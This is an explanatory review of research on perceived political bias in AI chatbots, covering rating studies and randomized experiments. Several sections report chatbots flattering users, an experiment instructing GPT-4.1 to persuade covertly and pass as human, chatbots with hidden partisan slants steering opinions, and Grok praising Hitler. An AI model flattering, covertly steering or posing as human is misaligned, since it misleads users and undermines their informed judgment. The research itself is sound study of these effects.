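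Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that both parties saw a significant bias toward Democratic views in nearly all the models. Some press coverage went further and reported that all the models leaned left. Every model's average was left of zero, but an average only slightly left of zero may be due to chance.

OpenAI responded that users can customise ChatGPT and that its Model Spec calls for an objective point of view. The researchers replied that they had studied how the default answers look to users, not what companies intend.

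### Models released by late summer 2025

The researchers later repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that raters again saw a noticeable left slant in all of them except Gemini, and this time they saw the strongest slant in Grok. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did in every case, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models for which Hall shows results by party.

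Individual answers could still lean the other way. Raters thought an answer about the death penalty from Amazon's Nova model leaned fairly far to the right.

Grok's score is surprising because Musk has promised political neutrality and because Grok's account on X had praised Hitler that July. But the score is an average over answers to standard questions, and a model can give conventional left-leaning answers to those while producing extremist posts under different instructions. Such an average reveals little about rare failures, although a single widely reported failure may affect a chatbot's reputation more than thousands of ordinary answers.

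### The neutrality instruction

In the first study, the researchers also tested whether telling the models to be neutral reduced perceived slant. Polarization Research Lab describes the instruction as a simple request for neutrality, while Fox Business reports that the researchers told a model its response appeared biased. The difference matters in practice because a developer could put a general request in a system prompt, but someone would have to notice that an answer seemed biased before telling the model so.

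When given the instruction, the models more often used terms such as "balance", "complex", "sides" and "careful consideration". Raters saw less slant in these answers and rated them higher in quality. They were also more likely to trust the answers and to consider using the model that wrote them.

Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who had seen the most to begin with. The room for improvement was limited, since a model that started at −0.17, as o3 did, could improve by only 0.17 before reaching zero. Republicans also became more interested in using the models in future, but the researchers call that increase modest. The effect on actual use may be smaller than the effect on stated interest, because people can say they would consider a chatbot and then not use it. Grimmer thinks perceived slant affects whether people come back to a product, but the study did not follow participants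 to test this.

Because the researchers varied the instruction, the experiment is good evidence that developers can change how slanted their models look without retraining them. It is weaker evidence that reduced slant raised trust, because the more cautious tone could have done so by itself. If a model won a reader's trust by adding "this is a complex issue" to an otherwise unchanged argument for abolishing the death penalty, that trust would be unwarranted, because the answer would be no fairer. Researchers could test whether tone or balance raises trust by adding cautious phrases to some answers and the missing opposing arguments to others, then comparing the ratings.

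### Whether people prefer neutral answers to agreeable ones

Hall finds it hopeful that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers scored as unslanted much higher in quality than slanted ones. Each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the other party did, but still below the unslanted ones. Jewish World Review quotes his explanation that people "really like when the model puts in the effort" to describe all the arguments.

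This comparison has a weakness if it relies on each rater's own view of what is slanted. A Democrat who reads an answer arguing for abolishing the death penalty, and agrees with it, may see it as common sense, report no slant and rate it highly. This would look like a preference for neutrality, even though the Democrat rated the answer highly because they agreed with it. The same pattern could appear if people who find an answer irritating rate it as both more slanted and lower in quality.

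Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers were one-sided. In their data, people approved slightly more of one-sided answers that agreed with them than of balanced ones. Their result seems the better guide to what people like, because their categories don't depend on the reader's opinion. In both studies, balanced answers were popular with both sides, but it is doubtful that people like them even more than ones that agree with them.

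### Partisan projection and other explanations

Ratings depend on both the answer and the person reading it. The Hoover Institution quotes Westwood as calling neutrality in technology "a moving target", because perceptions vary with the user's ideology and the topic. It is unclear how much of the reported slant comes from the answers.

Republicans and Democrats in the study usually both saw a left slant, and Republicans saw more of it. The hostile media effect, in which partisans see content as slanted against their own side, can explain the gap between the parties but not their agreement on the direction. For example, if each party saw an unslanted answer as 0.06 closer to the opposing side than it is, Republicans would score it −0.06 (left) and Democrats +0.06 (right). If the text itself also contributed −0.10, Republicans would score it −0.16 and Democrats −0.04, so both would see a left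 slant.

In this example, the average of the two parties' scores equals the text's contribution only because both parties distort it by the same amount in opposite directions. Nobody has shown that real Republicans and Democrats distort it equally.

The agreement might also come from a shared stereotype. Many Americans have heard that AI is "woke", and if the raters knew that AI had written the answers, people in both parties may have expected a left slant and found one. This could have shifted every score to the left, but it can't explain why OpenAI's models scored further left than Google's, because raters didn't know which company's answer they were reading. The ranking of the companies is therefore better supported than any one company's position relative to zero.

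Some raters may also have answered insincerely. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects that crowdsourced ratings can attract "expressive" responses, which people give to send a partisan message. A Republican might call a fair answer biased just to complain about technology companies. Democrats have less reason to complain that AI favours Democrats, so their ratings are harder to explain this way.

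Democrats and Republicans can agree that an answer leans left without both thinking it unfair. Most people who follow American politics can recognise abolishing the death penalty as a position more common among Democrats, and a Democrat could see that an answer favours Democrats and be happy with it. The Democrats' ratings are therefore good evidence that the slant was visible, but only weak evidence that it bothered them.

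### What changes when people know the chatbot, and it knows them

Hiding the models' names lets researchers study the effect of the text alone, but it keeps raters from considering who made the model, as they might in ordinary use. Raters judged xAI's answers among the most left-leaning without knowing that they came from Musk's company. If they had known, their opinions of Musk might have changed their ratings.

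*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment that named the chatbot. Among participants who were not warned about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. This result is consistent with the ratings of unlabelled answers, although it may look more partisan. If members of both parties think that ChatGPT leans left, only the Republicans among them will report a bias against their party.

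The ratings also cover only default answers, but ChatGPT can use what it remembers about a user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from a test of how much this memory changes the answers. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM graders scored the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

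With memory on, the answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They changed in what they emphasised, but not substantially in tone or sources. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. Ratings of default answers should therefore be a fair approximation of what most ChatGPT users saw, at least on questions like these. But because models graded the answers, the test can't show whether users noticed the shift. They might not have, because a slant toward one's own side is the easiest to miss.

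### When facts look slanted

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that their raters were mistaking facts for bias. They chose topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't settle, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many of them. They warn that perceived slant is only one standard companies and policymakers should consider.

Their argument is stronger for some topics than for others. Whether murderers deserve to die is mainly a question of values. The effects of tariffs and a higher minimum wage are partly questions for economists, so a reader could mistake an accurate summary of the research for an argument against one party's policy. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of the Washington Post test that reused these questions, makes this point about tariffs. Many Republicans used to cite the evidence that tariffs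 do harm, but that evidence now supports a position that the Post counted as left-leaning.

According to the same critique, some questions were also poorly worded. One was whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Few people will argue against academic freedom, so the wording steers a model toward that option. Raters may then have seen a slant in the model that came partly from the question.

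The question about military conquest is less of a problem for the ratings than for the Post's test, because raters could decide that opposing conquest favours neither party.

A neutral answer can also be wrong. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person should decide. Raters looking only for a partisan slant might have found none. Hall and his colleagues planned to test questions where the facts are clear. Hall suspects that when a chatbot presents its answers as fact, readers may perceive bias from the tone alone.

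### Ratings of newer models

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. OpenAI reported lower bias in its GPT-5 models a few months after the first ratings appeared, but it measured that with its own LLM grader. The newest large set of human ratings seems to be the one that Stray and colleagues published in May 2026, which includes the default answers of five models. The table shows their average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, with the balanced answer for comparison:

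| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Balanced answer, written by GPT 5.4 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, where the difference was negligible. The gap was largest for GPT, consistent with the first study, in which participants perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models. Liberals and conservatives rated the balanced answer almost equally, so a general distrust of AI among conservatives is unlikely to explain the gaps.

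Grok's scores from liberals and conservatives were nearly equal, but conservatives liked its answers no more than GPT's, and liberals liked them much less. On 95% of the issues, another answer in the study scored higher with one side and no lower with the other. Grok's balance also came partly from leaning in different directions on different subjects. Liberals liked its answers on abortion and affirmative action more than conservatives did, while conservatives preferred its answers on deportation and transgender athletes more than liberals did.

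The other models also varied by subject. On school vouchers and the legal protection of hate speech, most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives. Approval also fell when the user's question was politically charged. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall couldn't have found this in the earlier ratings because their questions weren't deliberately slanted.

Participants' comments help show what people react to. One person thought a Claude answer on birthright citizenship was biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Others found it dehumanising when answers weighed costs and benefits on moral questions. Giving each side the same number of arguments would not fix either problem.

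The two sets of ratings don show that Grok moved from the most left-leaning model to the most balanced one, or that Gemini lost its near-neutral position, because the studies measured different things. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked which party an answer favoured, while Stray and colleagues asked whether people approved of it, so a refusal could be rated neutral in the first study and poorly in the second. The questions also differed, and Stray and colleagues grouped people by their opinion on each issue, not by party.

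To measure change, researchers would need to put the 2025 questions to current models and have people judge the answers in the same way. The Washington Post put the questions to current models in 2026, but had a reporter and a model classify the answers. Hall told Harrison that surveys on this scale are too expensive to repeat regularly. He suggested that companies could survey small groups of users from time to time and train models to predict the ratings. But when his team tested models, they were poor at predicting which answers people would find biased.

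## Experiments that change how the chatbot behaves

Researchers test what happens when a chatbot takes a side during a conversation, which ratings of single answers can't show. They instruct copies of a model to agree with people, challenge them or favour a party, and randomly assign each participant to one version. If trust or opinions then differ between the groups, the chatbot's behaviour is the likely cause. Most participants in these experiments were American, and most conversations were short.

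### Chatbots that agree or disagree with the user

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version instructed to question their views and open them up to other perspectives, and a third with the unmodified model. A control group talked to GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

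People in this experiment saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, even though the sycophantic chatbots were designed to be slanted. They gave supporters of gun control reasons to favor it and opponents reasons to oppose it.

The sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The disagreeing chatbots reduced extremity by 2.28 points. These effects are small, as one would expect from a brief chat, but the chatbots that seemed unbiased changed extremity about as much as those that seemed highly biased.

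In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the chatbots supplied facts for or against the person's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeing version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing version. Without facts, the two groups showed no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

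This suggests that if a developer made a chatbot less flattering but didn't change which facts it chose, users would enjoy it less but it would influence them about as much. Selective facts are also hard for users to detect, because each fact may be true and users don't see what the chatbot left out.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar results outside politics. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants imagined being at fault in a personal conflict and read a reply about it, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The AI either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them. In the live chat, people who got an endorsement rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than people who got disapproval. They also trusted the AI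 6–9% more, depending on the measure, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

Participants often called the endorsing AI "objective" or "fair", although it was less likely to consider the other person's perspective. Friendliness doesn't seem to explain this. When Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies sounded warm or machine-like, the tone did not change how right people felt and affected only one of the two measures of trust.

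### Chatbots that defy partisan expectations

A chatbot can also surprise people by expressing views that don't fit its supposed party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and explain their position. Each person then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of either the person's own party or the opposing party, and it either agreed or disagreed with them.

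The researchers measured how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the out-party, using two scales from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, the average gap was 47.5 points. The table compares three groups with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them:

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth | Satisfaction with the discussion (1–5) | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
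| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Out-party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Out-party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

The out-party chatbot that agreed with people reduced polarisation most. People who talked to it also came to see the two parties' positions on their issue as 9.6 points closer together on a 100-point scale, even though their own positions did not change on average. The effect of the out-party chatbot that disagreed with people is doubtful, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

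Most of the effects didn't last. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the groups no longer differed in how they felt about the two parties.

People were most satisfied when the chatbot agreed with them, even if it came from the out-party, but their trust depended more on whether the chatbot behaved as its party would. The out-party chatbot that agreed with people lost almost as much trust as the own-party chatbot that disagreed, while the out-party chatbot that disagreed lost only about half as much.

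One likely reason is that the surprising chatbots seemed inaccurate. Participants rated them below the midpoint for how well they represented their party's views. If a chatbot claims to speak for Republicans and then defends a position few Republicans hold, people have some reason to trust it less. ChatGPT and its competitors don't normally claim to belong to a party, so they might lose less trust by disagreeing with a user.

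The trust result is also less secure than the polarisation result. Kim and colleagues did not plan the trust analysis in advance, and they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Trust was lower than among people whose chatbot shared both their party and their view, but some of the difference may be because that chatbot raised trust, not because the others reduced it.

People noticed agreement much more reliably than disagreement. When the own-party chatbot agreed with people, 97% said afterwards that it had mostly agreed, but when it disagreed, only 54% said it had mostly disagreed. Kim and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious. A polite chatbot may therefore be able to challenge people without many of them seeing it as an opponent, although those people may also have missed its point.

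### Chatbots with a hidden slant

The chatbots described so far took their stance from the user's, but critics of ChatGPT or Grok usually object to a chatbot that leans the same way whoever is asking. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots with a fixed stance on 299 American Democrats and Republicans. (Several of these researchers later wrote the paper arguing that neutrality is impossible.) Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and learned of the possible bias only at the end.

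In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after learning about them. One was something liberals usually support, either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. The other was something conservatives usually support, either covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, or acting alone in foreign policy.

On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot moved both parties to the right. The estimated odds of a larger move to the right were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot. On the conservative topics, Democrats moved toward whichever side their chatbot took. Republicans became less supportive after talking to the liberal chatbot, but the conservative one had no significant effect on them, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

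On the liberal topics, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people to the left. Yet the neutral chatbot scored near the centre of the Political Compass Test and declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements. A chatbot can therefore have little measured slant and still move opinions in one direction. This isn't necessarily a fault, because people who knew nothing about the Lacey Act may have had good reason to support it once they learned what it does.

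In the second task, people acted as the mayor of a city and divided money between four areas. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows how the plans changed, in percentage points, among people whose chatbot leaned toward the out-party:

| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
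| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about 8.4 points between the areas liberals tend to favour (education and welfare) and those conservatives tend to favour. That is a large change after an average of about five messages. However, the money was imaginary, and 48% of participants asked the chatbot what it would do. The result may reflect people's willingness to take advice on an unfamiliar task more than their political convictions.

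The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but they emphasised different things. The conservative one talked more about safety and security, for example. As with the selective facts in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a user would have to think about what was missing to see the slant.

After using a slanted chatbot, 54% of people said it was probably or definitely biased. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people said the same of the neutral chatbot. If 40% did, for instance, people could barely tell the difference.

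Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between people who noticed the bias and people who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing makes no difference, because the groups were small. The people who noticed may also have been those whose chatbot pushed its views hardest, which could hide any protection that noticing gave. Warning people before they use the chatbot, as in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, may also work differently from letting them notice for themselves.

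Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that seeing a chatbot as biased protects people by lowering their trust in it. Someone can decide that a chatbot is biased and still be persuaded by its argument for spending more on schools, which may be reasonable if the argument is good.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers

When a question has a factual answer, a chatbot's politics may matter less. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, studied this with 705 Americans. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot to check the headlines, and rated their trust again.

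The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning version could search only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles. The right-leaning version had the same setup, but with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both also consulted fact-checking organisations when possible and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 people chose one.

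The table shows the average change in trust in a headline:

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, but the chatbot called it unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
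| False, but the chatbot called it unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Most people recognised which way a chatbot leaned, but this made little difference to whether they accepted its verdict. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot leaned the same way as the person, a difference that He and colleagues call negligible. The main exception was that people gained less trust in a true headline far from their own politics if they also saw the chatbot as politically distant. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

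People also believed the chatbots when they were wrong. A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced people's trust in the headline by about as much as a correct one increased it. People resisted more when a chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because they were already sceptical of those headlines. Much of this trust in the chatbots was unwarranted by the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because it barely changed when the chatbot became less reliable. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers didn't choose the errors at random, and the chatbots probably made them on harder headlines.

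People's choices were far more partisan than their reactions. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals and three quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Participants had seen only a list of example news sources for each chatbot, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones or Fox News and Breitbart, so many were probably choosing between outlets they already had opinions about.

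### Hedged answers

In three of the four cases in the table, people trusted a headline less after the chatbot labelled it "Unverifiable", although the changes were not always significant. Hedging on a factual claim can therefore reduce trust in it as a "False" verdict does, but by less. A developer who tells a chatbot to avoid judging disputed claims might reduce belief in the true ones.

Hedges had a different effect in Cheng and colleagues' work on personal conflicts. The researchers report that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as quiet approval of what they had done, although the experiments had no neutral condition.

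People may have inferred the missing verdict differently because the headline was somebody else's claim, while the conflict concerned their own behaviour. If the same thing happens in politics, a supporter of the death penalty who says that it deters murder might take "the evidence is complex" as partial agreement, while an opponent might take it as a sign that the claim is weak. Both would then be content with the answer, the opposite of the hostile media effect. This is speculative, and neither team tested a chatbot that refuses political questions outright. Testing refusals properly would take at least two versions, one that refuses both sides and another that refuses only one side, because people may mind the unequal treatment more than the refusal.

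### Why people like neutral text and trust agreeable chatbots

These experiments seem to conflict with the studies in which people rated text. Raters trusted answers more when the model was told to be neutral, and people on both sides of an issue liked balanced answers. But in conversation, people trust a chatbot that agrees with them and call it unbiased.

Much of the conflict in the findings comes from comparing different things. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed people with one that disapproved of them, and Rathje and colleagues compared agreeable chatbots with ones that challenged users. People can trust an agreeable chatbot more than a hostile one without trusting it more than a balanced one.

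In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a GPT-3.5 chatbot that responded differently to users' opinions. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection, and had them discuss their view with the chatbot for five to ten rounds. A reinforcing version said it completely agreed and gave a supporting reason. An opposing version disagreed and gave a reason against the student's view. A balanced version gave one argument for the view and one against it.

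On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The table converts these figures to a scale from 0 to 1 and sets them beside the approval ratings from Stray and colleagues:

| Measure | Agrees with the person | Balanced | Opposes the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a written answer (Stray and colleagues) | About 0.75 | Almost 0.70 | Below 0.50 |
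| Trust in a chatbot after a conversation (Song and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Levels of approval and trust aren't directly comparable, but the order of the results can be compared. In both studies, balance and agreement did about equally well, and opposition did much worse. The balanced chatbot's lead over the reinforcing one was 0.32 points on the original scale, which could easily be due to chance. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.4 points.

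There are other reasons not to conclude that people trust a balanced chatbot more. Song and colleagues included perceived impartiality in their measure of trust, which favors a balanced chatbot. The students also answered the questions only after a further discussion with a person who disagreed with them, which may have affected how they remembered the chatbot. And few people feel as strongly about economic growth and the environment as they do about abortion, so the result may not hold for more divisive topics.

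The opposing chatbot was the least trusted but seemed to change the most minds. After talking to it, 59% of students changed their answer, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the reinforcing one. A third of the students whose chatbot agreed with them still changed their answer, which suggests that many were unsure to begin with. Even so, this is a second case in which people were influenced by a chatbot they had doubts about. Several students praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning, so they may have accepted its arguments without trusting it.

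Three other explanations could account for whatever conflict remains.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted the endorsing AI more whether they read a single reply or had a live conversation. The effect was no larger in the conversation, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a chatbot supporting people over several turns. However, the participants who read a reply had to imagine that it was about them, so they weren't reading as outsiders either.

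Raters usually read answers to a question that somebody else wrote. In the conversations, people first stated an opinion and the chatbot responded to it, so an opposing argument was also a criticism of them. This could make balance less welcome, but it didn't seem to in Song and colleagues' experiment, where students had defended a position before the balanced chatbot argued against it. The stakes may matter more than the format, since conservatives in the study by Stray and colleagues were only reading, yet they approved of a balanced answer on abortion much less than a conservative one.

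The most promising explanation seems to be that people understand "biased" differently depending on the question. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked raters which way an answer was biased, which people can notice without minding it. Asking whether a chatbot is biased, without mentioning a party, sounds more like asking whether it did something wrong. People who think their view is correct may see nothing wrong with a chatbot that confirms it.

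In Kim and colleagues' study, 97% of people recognised when an own-party chatbot agreed with them, so people in the other experiments probably noticed the agreement too but didn't count it as bias.

A sycophantic chatbot also has no fixed political leaning. Someone who has heard that AI is left-wing and then talks to a chatbot that supports their conservative views could sincerely report that it is less biased than they expected. They would be right that it doesn't favour the left in general, but they couldn't rely on its answer as a fair account of the evidence.

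To test this explanation, researchers could ask people their views on a subject such as abortion and assign them a chatbot that agrees with them, disagrees with them or is balanced. They could then ask which side the chatbot favoured, whether it was biased, and whether it had left out important arguments. If people with the agreeing chatbot said it favoured their side but wasn't biased, the wording of the question would explain much of the conflict. If they said it favoured neither side, they would have missed the slant.

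A balanced chatbot might earn just as much trust as an agreeable one and still be used less, which matters to a developer who is worried about losing users. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred the sycophantic chatbots when they had a choice, and most liberals and conservatives in the fact-checking experiment chose the chatbot on their own side.

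## Experiments that change what people are told about the chatbot

Most liberals in the fact-checking experiment chose the left-leaning chatbot after seeing only a list of news outlets that it might consult. People receive similar cues about real chatbots from politicians, journalists and the reputations of the companies that make them. To measure the effect of a cue alone, researchers can keep the chatbot the same and vary what they tell people about it. Two American experiments did this with well-known products. In one, researchers warned people about ChatGPT's politics before they talked to it. In the other, researchers disclosed or withheld the names of Grok and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search.

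### Four messages about ChatGPT

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University report an experiment with 2,144 Americans, which they ran in December 2025 and January 2026. They looked for people whose views on economics conflict with those of most academic economists. On each of six topics, people chose between two statements and rated their agreement with the one they chose, from 0 (none at all) to 4 (a great deal):

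| Topic | Misconception | Economists' view, as the researchers put it |
|---|---|---|
| Government budgets | A government in financial difficulty should cut spending, as a household would | Deficits are a tool for managing the economy and aren't always a problem |
| Rent control | It improves the amount and quality of affordable housing | It harms both |
| Immigration | Each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen | Immigration expands the economy and can create jobs for citizens |
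| Trade deficits | They shrink factories and send jobs abroad | They can mean cheaper goods and more investment |
| Tax cuts | They pay for themselves through growth | The extra growth is usually too small to replace the lost revenue |
| Buying American | It makes the country wealthier | It doesn't, because people get fewer goods for their money if prices are higher |

In the initial pool of 2,414 people, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. The researchers chose topics that would not all suit one party. For example, belief in rent control fits better with Democratic policy, while the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves fits better with Republican policy.

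Each person then discussed one of their misconceptions with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The model had hidden instructions to win the person over to the economists' consensus, using whatever arguments and tone would persuade them most, but without making up evidence. It was also instructed to try to pass as human, even though participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw only a waiting screen.

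A second group read a general message about bias. It said that ChatGPT learns from diverse material, that companies try to reduce its biases, and that no system can be perfectly neutral on everything. It advised people to treat the answers as helpful tools, not as the final word on contested issues.

A third group read a light warning that ChatGPT might favour the opposing party. Republicans read that its training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, which could subtly bias it against conservative positions. Democrats read the reverse, with cable news, X and conservative websites as the sources. Independents had to say which party they were closer to, so that the researchers could give them a warning too.

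The last group read a strong warning that made the claim about training data more firmly and added details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. They also saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party on economic policy, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House. The details and photographs were genuine, so Altman's record could make him look like an opponent of either party.

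### How much persuasion the warnings removed

ChatGPT reduced people's agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on average when they had seen no message. The reduction was 0.86 points after the strong warning, which is 28% less, and 0.93 points after the light warning, which is 23% less. Both percentages are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 16–40% for the strong warning and 9–35% for the light one.

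The next table compares each message with no message, adjusting for the topic and the person's initial view. A positive number means people kept more of the misconception.

| Message | Effect, in points | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General message | +0.03 | −0.15 to +0.20 |
| Light out-party warning | +0.27 | +0.10 to +0.44 |
| Strong out-party warning | +0.34 | +0.17 to +0.51 |

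The general message had almost no effect. The estimated effect was 0.03 points, about 2% of the 1.20 points, although the interval includes losses of up to about 17%. Both out-party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general message.

The details about Altman seem to have added little. The strong warning's effect was only 0.07 points larger than the light one's, which could easily be chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to those details, because the strong warning also said that the training data "causes" slanted answers, while the light one said "may cause".

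The strong warning reduced complete changes of mind by a larger proportion. Of the people who saw no message, 34.4% ended up either not agreeing with the misconception at all or choosing the economists' statement. Of those who read the warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, 22.1% still did, about a third fewer.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear difference between the parties in the warning's effect. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but a gap of that size would often arise by chance. There is some reason to expect a smaller effect among Republicans, because those who saw no message were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, so Republicans may have learned less from the warning. The effect also didn't vary detectably with the strength of people's partisanship, their prior trust in AI or their knowledge of the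 topic. It seemed strong on four of the six topics and close to zero on the other two, but there were too few people per topic to tell whether that pattern is real.

### Party loyalty or credibility

On its face, the contrast between the general message and the out-party warnings suggests that people were defending their party rather than discounting an unreliable source.

However, the general message was partly reassuring. It mentioned diverse sources and the companies' efforts to reduce bias, and gave people no particular reason to doubt what ChatGPT would tell them about rent control. A fairer comparison would use an equally specific criticism unrelated to party, such as a claim that the training data contained a lot of outdated economics. Researchers could also warn people that ChatGPT favours their own party, which this experiment did not do. If that warning also reduced persuasion,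 credibility would be the better explanation.

The transcripts offer a second test, because less effort from participants would point to credibility as the explanation, while more arguing would point to party loyalty. The researchers counted the words each person wrote. They also had GPT-5 mini compare transcripts in pairs and judge which person was more argumentative and, in a separate run, more dismissive. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons. A statistical model converted the results into a score for each person, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

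After the strong warning, people wrote and argued more. There was little evidence that they disengaged or became dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, and it does fit better than the idea that people stopped listening.

There are two reasons for caution. First, participants had to complete three rounds, so the experiment could hardly have detected the most obvious form of disengagement, closing the window, which is probably what an annoyed user would do. Second, arguing back is a sensible response to a source one has just been told is slanted, and in a transcript careful checking can look much like partisan defence.

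### Effects on trust

The strong warning also affected what people said about the conversation and about AI. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Effect of the strong warning |
|---|---|
| How persuasive the chatbot seemed | −0.31 |
| Support for politicians using AI to learn about policy | −0.24 |
| Willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's opinions | −0.20 |
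| General trust in chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 |

The warning barely changed general trust. An effect of −0.10 means that a typical person in the warned group trusted chatbots about as much as someone at the 46th percentile of the group with no message. In ratings of how persuasive the chatbot seemed, the typical warned person was at the 38th percentile of that group. The smaller effect on trust makes sense because the trust question asked about "topics you care about", and a warning about politics gives people little reason to doubt a chatbot's advice on cooking. So a general question about trust in AI can miss much of the distrust specific to politics.

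The chatbot was the same in every group, so people were responding to the message rather than to a change in the chatbot's reliability. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, the trust people lost had therefore not been fully warranted, and their new distrust wasn't warranted either. If the economists are right, people ended up with less accurate beliefs than they would have had without the warnings.

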